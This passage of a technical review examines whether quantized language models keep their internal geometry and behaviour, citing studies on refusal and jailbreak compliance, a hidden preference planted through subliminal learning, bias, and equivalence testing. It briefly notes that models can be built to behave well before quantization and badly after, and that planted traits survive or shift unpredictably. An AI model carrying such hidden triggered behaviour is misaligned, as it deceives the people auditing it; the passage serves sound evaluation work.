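| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.988 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

A sparse feature has a separate value at each token, so errors don't cancel across tokens. Ignoring thresholds, the correlation between its values before and after quantization depends on how much the feature normally varies compared with the error of 0.34.

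| Normal spread of the feature's readings | Correlation with the original readings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |

The same rounding error barely changes a refitted direction or a strong feature, but it makes a weak feature much noisier. Testing on more tokens would measure the correlation more precisely but would not raise it.

Frozen probes also read single tokens, but researchers choose properties that separate the examples well. In this example, the classes are 20 apart and the error along the probe is 0.34, so hardly any two examples would swap order. A probe for a subtle property could do much worse, despite the good results for harmfulness and personal information.

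Averaging removes only the random part of the error. If quantization pushes all toxic texts in one direction and non-toxic texts in another, averaging more texts won't remove that difference. Makarov's results suggest that some of the NF4 error is systematic in this way. With 2,000 texts per class, random errors in the example would move the mean difference by only 3.5% of its length, whereas Makarov measured 11 to 13% with that many comments. This is only a hint, because the example's numbers don't come from the models Makarov tested.

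A better test is to refit the direction at both precisions with 100, 400 and 1,600 texts per class. If the cosine between the two directions keeps rising towards 1 as texts are added, the differences were mostly random. If it levels off at 0.97, for example, quantization has turned the direction by about 14°.

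## What similar geometry says about behaviour

Under NF4, Mistral-7B kept its steering directions but got much worse at maths. How much we can infer about behaviour from geometry is partly a logical question and partly an empirical one.

### When matching hidden states guarantee matching outputs

If two checkpoints have identical final hidden states and identical output layers, they give every token the same score and therefore the same probability. Identical hidden states alone don't guarantee this. In one test from *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa rounded only the output layer of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to 3 bits. The layers below it stayed at 16 bits, so every hidden state was unchanged and any similarity score would have been perfect. The probability of the answer they were tracking still fell from about 54% to 42%.

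Even if the quantized and original models have identical hidden states at an earlier layer, their outputs can still differ, because the quantized model then processes those states with rounded weights.

Real checkpoints match only approximately. Let wₐ and w_b be the output layer's vectors for the two highest-scoring tokens, and let g be the gap between their scores. A hidden error e changes the gap by (wₐ − w_b)·e, so the order is certain to stay the same only if

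‖e‖ < g / ‖wₐ − w_b‖.

Suppose the final hidden state has length 100, the error has length 22 and wₐ − w_b has length 1. The error could then reduce the gap by up to 22, so only gaps larger than that are safe in every case. An error in a random direction in 5,120 dimensions would typically change the gap by just 0.3, which is why most predictions stay the same. A small hidden error therefore makes agreement likely but doesn't guarantee it. A high CKA is weaker evidence of agreement, because it doesn't limit the error on any particular token.

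A geometric check also covers only the texts in its sample, and quantization can affect one kind of prompt and not another. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared bf16 and 4-bit chat models in two settings. When Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B wrote harmful content exactly as often as the bf16 version, according to an automatic judge. In the other setting, the models received jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals, and opened the reply themselves. The 4-bit model complied with 34.8% of these prompts and the bf16 version with 45.0%, a difference that testing only the first setting would have missed. People can also deliberately build models that behave well before quantization and badly after it.

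Small differences also compound when a model writes its own text. Kaya's 8-bit models predicted a fixed text about as well as the originals did, but only 7 to 35% of their replies matched the originals' token for token. Running the same bf16 weights twice gave identical replies every time. Even if each token had only a 2% chance of changing, only about 8% of 128-token replies would match completely.

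Two replies can be worded differently and still be the same kind of reply. The judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of the prompts, but in both directions, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within sampling error. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) describes the same pattern in benchmark scores, where a quantized model can lose some correct answers and gain others by chance. Whether a model's behaviour has changed therefore depends on whether one compares individual answers or overall rates.

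### Different hidden states, same behaviour

A model's geometry can also change a lot without its behaviour changing. A QuaRot-style rotation is the simplest example, although rotations don't affect CKA. Other changes do lower CKA without changing the outputs.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study this in networks with two linear layers, where the hidden state is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. Every hidden state changes from h to Qh, but the output is the same:

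W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

Q can stretch some directions more than others, which a rotation cannot do. If 100 hidden directions have equal variance and Q stretches one of them a hundredfold, CKA falls from 1 to 0.10. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged a network's hidden states in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly.

Ordinary PTQ involves no training after rounding, so the model has little opportunity to drift in this way. Distillation gives a model more opportunity, because training continues and rewards only the right outputs. However, Braun and colleagues find that in these linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights restricts which hidden representations are possible, while robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Rounding disturbs the weights, so networks that have to tolerate it may have less freedom to drift than the elephant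 example suggests.

Nielsen and Marconato (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove a related result for a family of models that includes language models. A small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their representations are similar. This can happen because KL divergence gives very little weight to tokens with very low probability under the reference model, so hidden states can shift in ways that change those tokens' scores a lot while barely increasing the divergence.

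*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity is sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity. In the proof, two sets of hidden states are similar when they contain exactly the same information about the input, and the theorem concerns what an ideal reader could extract from each set. This offers limited reassurance about quantization, because a quantized model has to use the layers it already has. For example, rotating the final hidden states without adjusting the output layer to match would preserve all the information, but the model would write nonsense.

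Almudévar and Ortega also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from image models. For each pair, they fitted a map from one layer to the other and checked whether the second model's classifier still worked on the mapped states. The classifier nearly always kept more than 95% of its accuracy when the representations were almost perfectly similar, and it often did when they were not similar. The experiments included no Transformers, so it is unclear whether the 95% figure would hold for language models.

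### One preference, two quantizers

Masud and Shefa provide the most striking example of behaviour changing while internal measurements look stable. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a hidden preference through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. They told a "teacher" copy of the model to prefer pandas, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned two students on 7,500 of these lists. They trained two control models on lists from a teacher with no such instruction. They then asked every model for its favourite animal in 50 ways and averaged the probability that the answer began with "panda".

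They quantized the models with NF4 and HQQ (half-quadratic quantization), neither of which needs calibration text. Both methods used groups of 64 weights and left the output layer at 16 bits, and their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. The table gives the panda probability for each of the two students. The last column is for students that learned the preference from text that openly mentions pandas.

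| Version | Controls (mean) | Students trained on numbers | Students trained on panda text |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 17% | 53%, 56% | 51%, 51% |
| 8-bit HQQ | 17% | 57%, 57% | 52%, 52% |
| 4-bit HQQ | 17% | 61%, 67% | 50%, 52% |
| NF4 | 18% | 28%, 30% | 53%, 51% |

HQQ strengthened the hidden preference and NF4 removed most of it. The gap in preference between the student and the controls was 1.23 and 1.30 times its 16-bit size under HQQ, and 0.27 and 0.30 times under NF4.

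Masud and Shefa shuffled the 4-bit HQQ errors among the weights within each group of 64, so that every error kept its size but landed on a different weight. Across four shuffles, preference strength ranged from 0.22 to 1.58. The HQQ and NF4 results both fall inside that range, so either could have come from an arbitrary arrangement of errors of this size. They therefore don't show that HQQ generally strengthens preferences or that NF4 generally weakens them. Random Gaussian noise of the same size lowered the panda probability in all three draws, by between 1 and 22 percentage points.

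The internal measurements changed much less. Let d be the student's weights minus the original model's weights, and let d_Q be the same difference after quantizing both models. The share of d that quantization preserves along d's direction, ⟨d_Q, d⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩, was 0.998 under HQQ and 0.994 under NF4.

The formula ignores everything perpendicular to d, so this result doesn't establish the near-perfect preservation it suggests. The fine-tuning change had a length of about 5.7, spread over some 6.5 billion weights, or roughly 0.00007 per weight. Four-bit rounding errors are normally many times larger, and subtracting one quantized model from the other doesn't fully cancel them. Under HQQ, the errors of the student and the original model had a cosine of 0.88, so their difference was still about half as long as either error (√(2 × 0.12) ≈ 0.49). The quantized difference d_Q is therefore probably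 mostly rounding noise, though it still contains the original change.

The second measurement was a direction in the hidden states at layer 14, the average difference between the student and the original model on 200 prompts about numbers. Under 4-bit HQQ, this direction kept a cosine of roughly 0.9 with its 16-bit version and up to 98% of its strength. Random noise preserved the direction about as well, but lowered the panda probability where HQQ raised it. So how well this direction is preserved doesn't predict which way the behaviour will change.

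Masud and Shefa did not measure the direction under NF4, where the preference nearly disappeared. The direction may have been badly damaged there, in which case measuring it would have correctly revealed a problem. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26°, which is not tiny. Measuring a single layer halfway through the model also can't show what happens in the second half.

The openly trained students were much more stable. Across the quantizers, their range of strengths was about five times narrower than that of the students trained on numbers. Under the shuffled and negated errors, it was only about 2.5 times narrower, running from 0.64 to 1.19. But the openly trained students had trained for nine steps, compared with 342 for the others, and their weights had changed by a different amount. Masud and Shefa therefore can't say whether subliminal learning itself makes a preference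 fragile. They tested one model, one harmless preference and two training seeds, and measured only the first token of the answer.

### The same test on refusals

Kaya ran similar controls on refusals, in a study with pre-registered tests. The two clear changes were Llama-3.2-3B's drop in compliance with jailbreaks and a rise, from 18.0% to 24.2%, in how often Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits continued a harmful reply after Kaya supplied its opening.

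Shuffled errors and Gaussian noise of the same size shifted the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. By contrast, scaling the real rounding error from its mirror image to twice its actual size changed behaviour almost in proportion to the scale. Even at half the real error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although its predictions of ordinary text had barely changed. Like the panda experiment, these results show that the particular pattern of errors matters, and they involve a behaviour that people care about more.

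Kaya also checked whether quantization moved the hidden states along the direction that controls refusal. It did in both affected models, but quantized versions whose refusals had not changed showed the same kind of movement, so this measurement would have raised false alarms. In the panda experiment, a direction stayed largely in place while behaviour changed. A likely reason for both mismatches is that the final answer depends on many directions and on every later layer, and measuring one direction misses most of that.

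### Distillation that improves answers and disturbs geometry

*Beyond Output Matching*, by Tu and colleagues at PayPal, argues that preserving geometry does help behaviour. They compared three ways of producing an NVFP4 model: PTQ, quantization-aware distillation (QAD), and QAD with an extra term that rewards high CKA. They tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on competition maths (AIME25), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-D) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

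| Model and version | AIME25 | GPQA-D | LiveCodeBench | Average CKA | Last-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, bf16 | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, PTQ | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-4B, QAD | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, QAD with CKA | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Nemotron, bf16 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Nemotron, PTQ | 85.0 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
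| Nemotron, QAD | 87.9 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 0.958 | 0.740 |
| Nemotron, QAD with CKA | 88.3 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 0.994 | 0.985 |

The argument starts from the freedom that the theoretical results describe. Tu and colleagues suspect that ordinary QAD, whose loss is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, uses this freedom to find shortcuts which work on the training text but harm long reasoning, where a model has to carry consistent information through dozens of layers. Their remedy is the loss

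KL + c × (average CKA mismatch over the layers), with c = KL / (average CKA mismatch).

The method recalculates c at every training step and treats it as a constant when it updates the weights, so the two terms always have equal size. On Qwen3-4B, this made each step 0.5% slower and increased peak memory use by 7%.

The comparison between the two distilled versions supports the argument. Adding the CKA term raised all three of Qwen's scores and two of Nemotron's, and left Nemotron's third unchanged. Some of these gains are small, though. AIME25 has 30 problems, so Qwen's 3.8-point gain is about one more correct answer per run, and Nemotron's 0.4-point gain is almost nothing. The tables give no confidence intervals.

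The PTQ results are hard to reconcile with the idea that CKA measures what a model needs for reasoning. The PTQ version of Qwen has the highest CKA of the three quantized versions but the lowest score on every test. Its average CKA rounds to 1.00, yet it lost almost 17 points on AIME25. For Nemotron, PTQ and QAD with the CKA term have practically the same average CKA, 0.993 and 0.994, but their AIME25 scores differ by 3.3 points. Plain QAD, with a last-layer CKA of only 0.740, scores higher than PTQ on that test. Tu and colleagues avoid claiming that a higher CKA always means higher accuracy.

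Qwen's CKA could stay so high for at least two reasons. Massive activations may dominate the score. The score is also computed on text given to both models, whereas a reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens before it answers an AIME25 problem, which gives errors time to accumulate.

If the CKA term does help, the reason may be that it gives every layer its own training signal, not that it preserves geometry. Another per-layer signal might work just as well. Tu and colleagues argue that matching the hidden states token by token would be too brittle at 4 bits. Training a fourth version with a token-by-token loss would test that claim and show whether CKA in particular is worth preserving.

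### Do similarity scores track behaviour in general?

In 2021, before 4-bit language models were common, Ding and colleagues proposed that a good measure of similarity between networks' internal geometry should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. As a first test, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with those of least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two networks trained from different random seeds.

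CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the directions had been removed. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance detected the change when about 85% of the directions had been removed and probe accuracy was 70%. PWCCA detected it at about 55%, when probe accuracy was 75%.

They then measured how well each score ranks networks by behaviour. In each collection of networks or layers, they took the most accurate one as the reference and computed how far each of the others was from it and how much their accuracy differed. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and accuracy difference for the language models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

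| What differs between the networks | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | probe accuracy (question answering) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted directions and pretraining seed | probe accuracy (film reviews) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | accuracy on sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
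| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The scores work well when the differences are large, such as those between an early and a late layer, but they are close to useless for ranking similar networks by their accuracy on unusual inputs. A bf16 model and its 4-bit version are even more alike than two networks trained from different seeds, so the lower rows are probably more relevant. This is an extrapolation, because none of these tests involved quantization.

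*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, compared 24 similarity measures on six tests across language, image and graph networks. No measure was best everywhere, although CKA ranked first overall for language. For BERT on film reviews, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the difference in two models' output probabilities, but −0.06 with the difference in their accuracy. This makes sense, because two models can make different mistakes and still have the same accuracy. It also suggests that hidden-state similarity, if it predicts anything about a quantized model, is more likely to predict changes in individual predictions than changes in a benchmark score.

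In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models, varying the size, the amount of training data and settings such as batch size, and then quantized them with GPTQ. Their measures describe the geometry of a single model rather than compare two checkpoints. The main measure, effective rank, estimates how evenly a matrix spreads over its available directions.

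Two measures of geometry added little to a prediction of the quantized models' loss based on model size, compute and data. Models whose output matrix had a higher effective rank tended to have lower loss (rank correlation −0.69), but the correlation shrank to −0.21 after controlling for the training settings. Adding this measure to the prediction raised the share of explained variance by 0.6 percentage points. For the effective rank of the final hidden states, the gain was 0.4 points.

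The strong first correlation is also not specific to quantization. Kulkarni and colleagues found almost the same value, −0.70, for loss before quantization, so the correlation mostly reflects which models were better to begin with. The exception was a group of the smallest models whose output matrix had collapsed onto very few directions. These could perform well at full precision, but GPTQ could then damage them severely. All 108 models had at most 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, so the results may not hold at the sizes people deploy.

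### What a geometric check is good for

Comparing geometry can help locate the damage from quantization, whereas a benchmark score can show only that the model got worse. *SPEAR* quantizes one weight matrix at a time, keeps the rest at 16 bits, and records how far the CKA of the final hidden states falls. A few matrices caused most of the damage, but these varied with the model's size and the quantization settings, so a list made for one 4-bit version may not apply to another. SPEAR then adds small corrections, mainly to the most damaged matrices. With one scale per channel, the corrections reversed 56 to 75% of the increase in perplexity caused by quantization. It is sensible to use geometry to choose where to intervene, then check the model's output to see whether the intervention worked.

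Geometric measures can also distinguish mild damage from collapse, as CKA did in the factual-recall study by Zhou and colleagues. A collapse like the one at 2 bits justifies discarding a checkpoint before spending money on benchmarks.

Using geometric similarity to compare quantizers is riskier. It makes sense when the candidates are alike, as in Zhang and colleagues' choice among PTQ methods. It fails when one candidate has had further training, since CKA would rank the PTQ version of Qwen3-4B above both distilled versions. It is also no basis for choosing a quantizer when the concern is a specific behaviour. HQQ and NF4 made errors of nearly equal size but had opposite effects on the panda preference. In Kaya's tests, AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B's, and a 4-bit format from llama.cpp changed neither model's behaviour.

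A geometric check is most useful for deciding whether interpretability tools carry over to the quantized model, because that depends on the hidden states. If a frozen probe still separates harmful from harmless prompts, it has carried over, even if the model's refusals have changed. But the same probe score may now imply different behaviour. For example, a detector for the panda direction at layer 14 would probably give similar readings at 16 bits and under 4-bit HQQ, even though the preference had become stronger.

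Checking old probes matters most for distilled checkpoints. Plain QAD brought Nemotron's AIME25 score to within 1.2 points of the original, so a team looking only at benchmarks would have little reason to doubt its old probes. But the last-layer CKA was 0.740, so probes that read that layer may well fail. The version with the CKA term scores 0.985, which is more promising but can't rule out a rotation. The only way to know whether a probe still works is to run it on the distilled model with labelled examples.

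## Behavioural tests and reading the results together

Only direct tests can show whether a quantized model still refuses, reasons or recommends as it did before. Five measurements cover most of what can change.

| Measurement | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between next-token probabilities on saved text | small shifts, before any answer changes | which behaviour the shift affects |
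| Flip rate of the top token on saved text | the places where the two models' own texts would split | whether the new token is worse or just different |
| Item-by-item agreement on a benchmark | right answers lost and gained | changes in replies that have no single right answer |
| Long generation, with each model writing its own text | errors that build up, loops, replies that never finish | rare behaviours |
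| The specific behaviour at stake, such as refusals | the change that matters for this deployment | everything else |

Fluent text is no substitute for testing the specific behaviour, as the panda preference in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* showed.

All five measurements should use the exact weights and serving software that users will get. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in vLLM and measured 17.7% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the bf16 model. A spot check of the same checkpoint in another library showed a much smaller drop, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. A team that tested only in the other library would have missed the problem.

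The scoring has to stay fixed too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a 16-bit model's replies to GSM8K maths problems. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the replies were identical.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 benchmark items. The quantized model misses 60 that the bf16 model got right, and gets 56 right that the bf16 model missed. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, but at least 116 answers have changed, since the quantized model can also replace one wrong answer with another.

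Reruns of the same bf16 model give a noise floor for this number. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 25,000 items. In a plain rerun, 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong, and 2.4 to 2.8% switched when the rerun used other software, fewer GPUs or an older type of GPU. With the 4-bit version, 12.6% switched, so the 11.6% in the example is ordinary for 4 bits and far above the noise floor.

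A high flip rate doesn't by itself mean that a model got worse, because accuracy falls only when more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An FP8 version of the same model flipped 8.7% of the items, and its accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the original. Another version, which kept the original weights but ran attention in 8 bits, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points.

Kübler and colleagues test that balance with a version of McNemar's test, which checks whether losses make up more than half of the items on which the models disagree. If quantization did no net harm, each of the 116 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 60 or more losses would occur about 39% of the time. The example therefore provides no real evidence of a drop in accuracy, even though many answers changed.

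This kind of cancellation is common. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each with results for every item. The median share of items that switched was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had changed in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, out of 198 items, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original got right, and 34 right that the original got wrong.

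### Agreement between base and quantized models

In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Baha Rababah and colleagues propose reporting correctness agreement, the share of items that both models get right. Accuracy alone leaves this share wide open. Two models that each score 60% could share anything from 20 to 60% of the items. Agreement C and the two accuracies A and A′ together give the share of items that switch between right and wrong:

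share that switches = A + A′ − 2C.

If the bf16 model in the example gets 700 items right, the quantized model gets 696 right, and both models get 640 of the same items right, the formula gives 0.700 + 0.696 − 1.280 = 0.116, as expected.

Rababah and colleagues used llama.cpp to quantize four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to between 8 and 2 bits and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The highest agreement was 0.682, for a 6-bit Mistral-7B on the science questions of ARC. They interpret this as a flip rate of 31.8%, but that includes questions that both the original and quantized models got wrong. The two models' accuracies were 80.8% and 71.0%, so only 15.4% of the questions switched between right and wrong.

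Even the 15.4% may have little to do with quantization. On ARC, every model's score moved by 10 to 17 points between the original and the 8-bit version, and Vicuna-7B's went up. Kübler and colleagues measured a change of about 0.1 points for 8-bit weights. From 8 bits to 4, each model's ARC score varied by at most 1.3 points, so the originals probably ran with a different prompt or scoring method. The study does show that agreement with the original on ARC was practically the same at 4 bits as at 8, and fell by 3 to 7 points at 2 bits.

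Guessing can also produce low agreement. Vicuna-7B scored 52% on WinoGrande both before and after rounding to 6 bits, but agreement was only 0.294. WinoGrande questions have two options, so 52% is barely better than chance, and two models guessing independently at that accuracy would both be right on 27% of the items. Items that the original model can only guess at are therefore poor tests of what quantization changed.

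### Answer diversity and style

Accuracy can't measure how quantization changes a model's answers when many answers are acceptable. Kurtskhalia (2026) tested this case in *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias*, comparing bf16 with 8-bit weights and with 4-bit AWQ weights on Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In one set of 96 prompts, a car buyer describes a situation and the model must recommend a brand. Each model answered every prompt 20 times at each precision, using the same random seeds across precisions.

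In the 8-billion-parameter model, 4-bit weights made the answers more repetitive. The chance that two replies to the same prompt recommended the same brand rose from 77.6% to 82.7%. The increase was significant after correction for multiple tests, and regenerating all the replies gave a similar increase of 4.4 points. The median change across prompts was zero, so the increase came from a minority of them. The largest shift was on a prompt about a driver who can charge only at public stations. The bf16 model recommended Tesla 13 times and three other brands a total of 7 times, while the 4-bit model recommended Tesla all 20 times.

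Kurtskhalia found no significant narrowing in the two larger models, but their style changed. In replies to a second set of prompts that asked for a country, the 14-billion-parameter model used 19% more em dashes at 4 bits and the 32-billion-parameter model used 12% more. None of the models gave more stereotyped answers at 4 bits, although some of these tests used only about two dozen prompts and could have detected only large effects. The narrowing also depended on the task and the sampling. The 8-billion-parameter model didn't narrow its choice of countries, and with less random sampling the change in brands was no longer significant.

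Kurtskhalia measured the small model's brand probabilities directly and found that they were more concentrated at 4 bits, even though the model was less certain of its next token on average. The extra uncertainty was in the wording, so next-token probabilities alone would have wrongly suggested more varied answers. Detecting a change like this requires sampling many replies to the same prompt and counting the distinct answers.

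### Bias

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models at five precision levels on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a benchmark about social groups. They used only questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times. For questions on which the bf16 model never chose the stereotyped answer, the table gives the share on which the quantized model chose it at least once.

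| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |

Rath and Maliakkal argue that standard quality metrics miss this damage. They report in their abstract that perplexity rises by less than 3% at 4 bits, but in their table this is true only of Mistral. The larger increases for the other two models were some indication of the damage.

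The study has no second set of bf16 runs, so part of each percentage could be sampling noise. If a model has a 10% chance of choosing the stereotyped answer to a question, it has a 59% chance of never choosing it in five runs, and a 41% chance of choosing it at least once in five new runs. The question could therefore look newly biased even if the model hadn't changed. The noise is probably small here, because the bf16 models nearly always gave the stereotyped answer in all five runs or in none, and the 8-bit figures are low. However, the 8-bit runs reused the same seeds, which may make the noise look smaller than it is. Five more bf16 runs with new seeds would show how much of each percentage is noise.

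The table also includes changes in only one direction. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) counted changes in both directions across 50 quantized versions of 10 models on 13 datasets. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score showed no significant change. Responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change when the original model was uncertain as when it was confident. When overall scores did change, they were about as likely to improve as to worsen.

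The two studies' results may differ partly because they obtained answers differently. Rath and Maliakkal asked the models to reply with a letter, and at bf16 the models chose "unknown" 76% of the time. Hua and colleagues selected the option whose text had the highest average probability. By that method the models almost never chose "unknown" on BBQ, so the test could hardly detect a drop in "unknown" answers after quantization. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar conflict. Quantization reduced stereotyping as measured by the probabilities of fixed sentences but increased it in generated text. A bias test should therefore collect answers the same way the deployed product does.

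### Rare words

A small model can keep using a word after losing the word's meaning. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words, using the quantized files that people download to run models on their own computers. In separate prompts, they asked for three sentences containing the word and for a definition. An automatic scorer compared the definitions with lists of synonyms, and two language models also graded them as a check on the scorer.

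At about 2.6 bits per weight, three of the files produced almost no usable output. In models below 2 billion parameters, the share of correct definitions fell by 20 to 67% of its original value. Granite-4.0-H-1B included the requested word 89% of the time, compared with 91% at 16 bits, but its share of correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. The 16-bit version defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The 2-bit version used the word in the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe," although its output also described "dirge" as not being an English word.

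The losses were much smaller at 4 bits. With the common Q4_K_M format, no model of 1 billion parameters or more lost a statistically significant number of definitions, although 429 words are too few to rule out a loss of a percentage point or two. The two smallest models lost 8% and 12%. With Q4_K_S, a more aggressive 4-bit variant, three of the larger models lost 3 to 6%. These labels are only approximate; *QuantiBias* (2026) found that some mixed-precision files contained 11 to 40% more bits per weight than their names implied.

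Perplexity was a poor guide to how many definitions a model lost. At 2 bits, it rose by 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and 48% in Granite-4.0-H-1B, but Qwen lost 4% of its definitions and Granite lost 44%. The 2-bit files of Llama-3.2-1B from two suppliers lost 61% and 44% of their definitions.

Larger models did better in the tests of brands and rare words, but Hua and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size for bias, where bit-width mattered more. Across datasets, an average of 2% of bias scores changed significantly with 8-bit weights, and 9 to 13% with the various 4-bit methods. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 0.6 points on GSM8K but disagreed on 17.7% of the items. In five of eight such comparisons, drawing a different sample of calibration text changed which method did better. A behavioural result therefore applies to one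 particular checkpoint and may not hold for another with the same bit-width.

### How to support a claim of "no change"

A non-significant difference is weak evidence that nothing changed, because a small test can miss a real change. An equivalence test is better. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains the usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST). TOST starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, then checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Two checkpoints count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin.

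For paired right-or-wrong items, the interval is approximately

D ± 1.645 × √((p − D²) / n),

where D is the difference in accuracy, p is the share of items that switched and n is the number of items. In the 1,000-item example, this gives −0.4 ± 1.8 points, or −2.2 to +1.4. With a margin of 2 points, the test is inconclusive. McNemar's test found no sign of harm in the same data, but a loss of slightly more than 2 points remains possible.

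**The margin should be set before anyone sees the data.** The margin is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and the verdict can depend heavily on it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of models by their loss. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten at 0.03. Anyone who sees the data first can choose a margin that makes the models count as equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore treats a margin taken from the data only as a limit on how large the effect could be, and doesn't claim equivalence. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with a margin set in advance.

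A difference can also be statistically significant but lie within the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the margin of 10.

**Use enough items.** For a margin m, Singh calculates the number of items as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m².

With p = 0.116 and m = 0.02, this gives 1,793 items. The 0.842 gives two truly equal models about a 60% chance of passing, rather than the intended 80%, because the interval has to stay inside the margin at both ends. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to 2,484 items. Halving the margin would quadruple the required number.

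**Resample whole documents.** Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so treating them as independent makes intervals too narrow. Suppose a study measures the hidden error on 200 documents of 500 tokens each, and errors within a document have a correlation of just 0.02. The variance of the average is then 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11, times what it would be for independent tokens. The 100,000 tokens are worth only about 9,100, and the interval should be 3.3 times as wide. To compute a realistic interval:

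1. Draw 200 documents at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recompute the measure on all the tokens in the drawn documents, keeping each bf16 hidden state paired with its 4-bit counterpart.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 90% of the results.

Kurtskhalia resampled whole prompts for the same reason, since 20 replies to one prompt are not 20 independent tests.

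**Testing many layers and measures requires a correction.** If nothing has changed and a study tests 32 layers at the 5% level, it will find one or two "changed" layers on average. Holm's method corrects for this. With 32 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/32, the next below 0.05/31, and so on until one fails. The same correction applies when a study reports which layers passed an equivalence test. It isn't necessary for the claim that every layer is equivalent, because that claim already requires all 32 tests to pass.

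### A complete test with invented numbers

A team wants to serve an 8-billion-parameter chat model in NVFP4. A probe at layer 20 of the bf16 model flags harmful requests, and the team wants to know whether the probe will still work and the model will still refuse such requests after quantization. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

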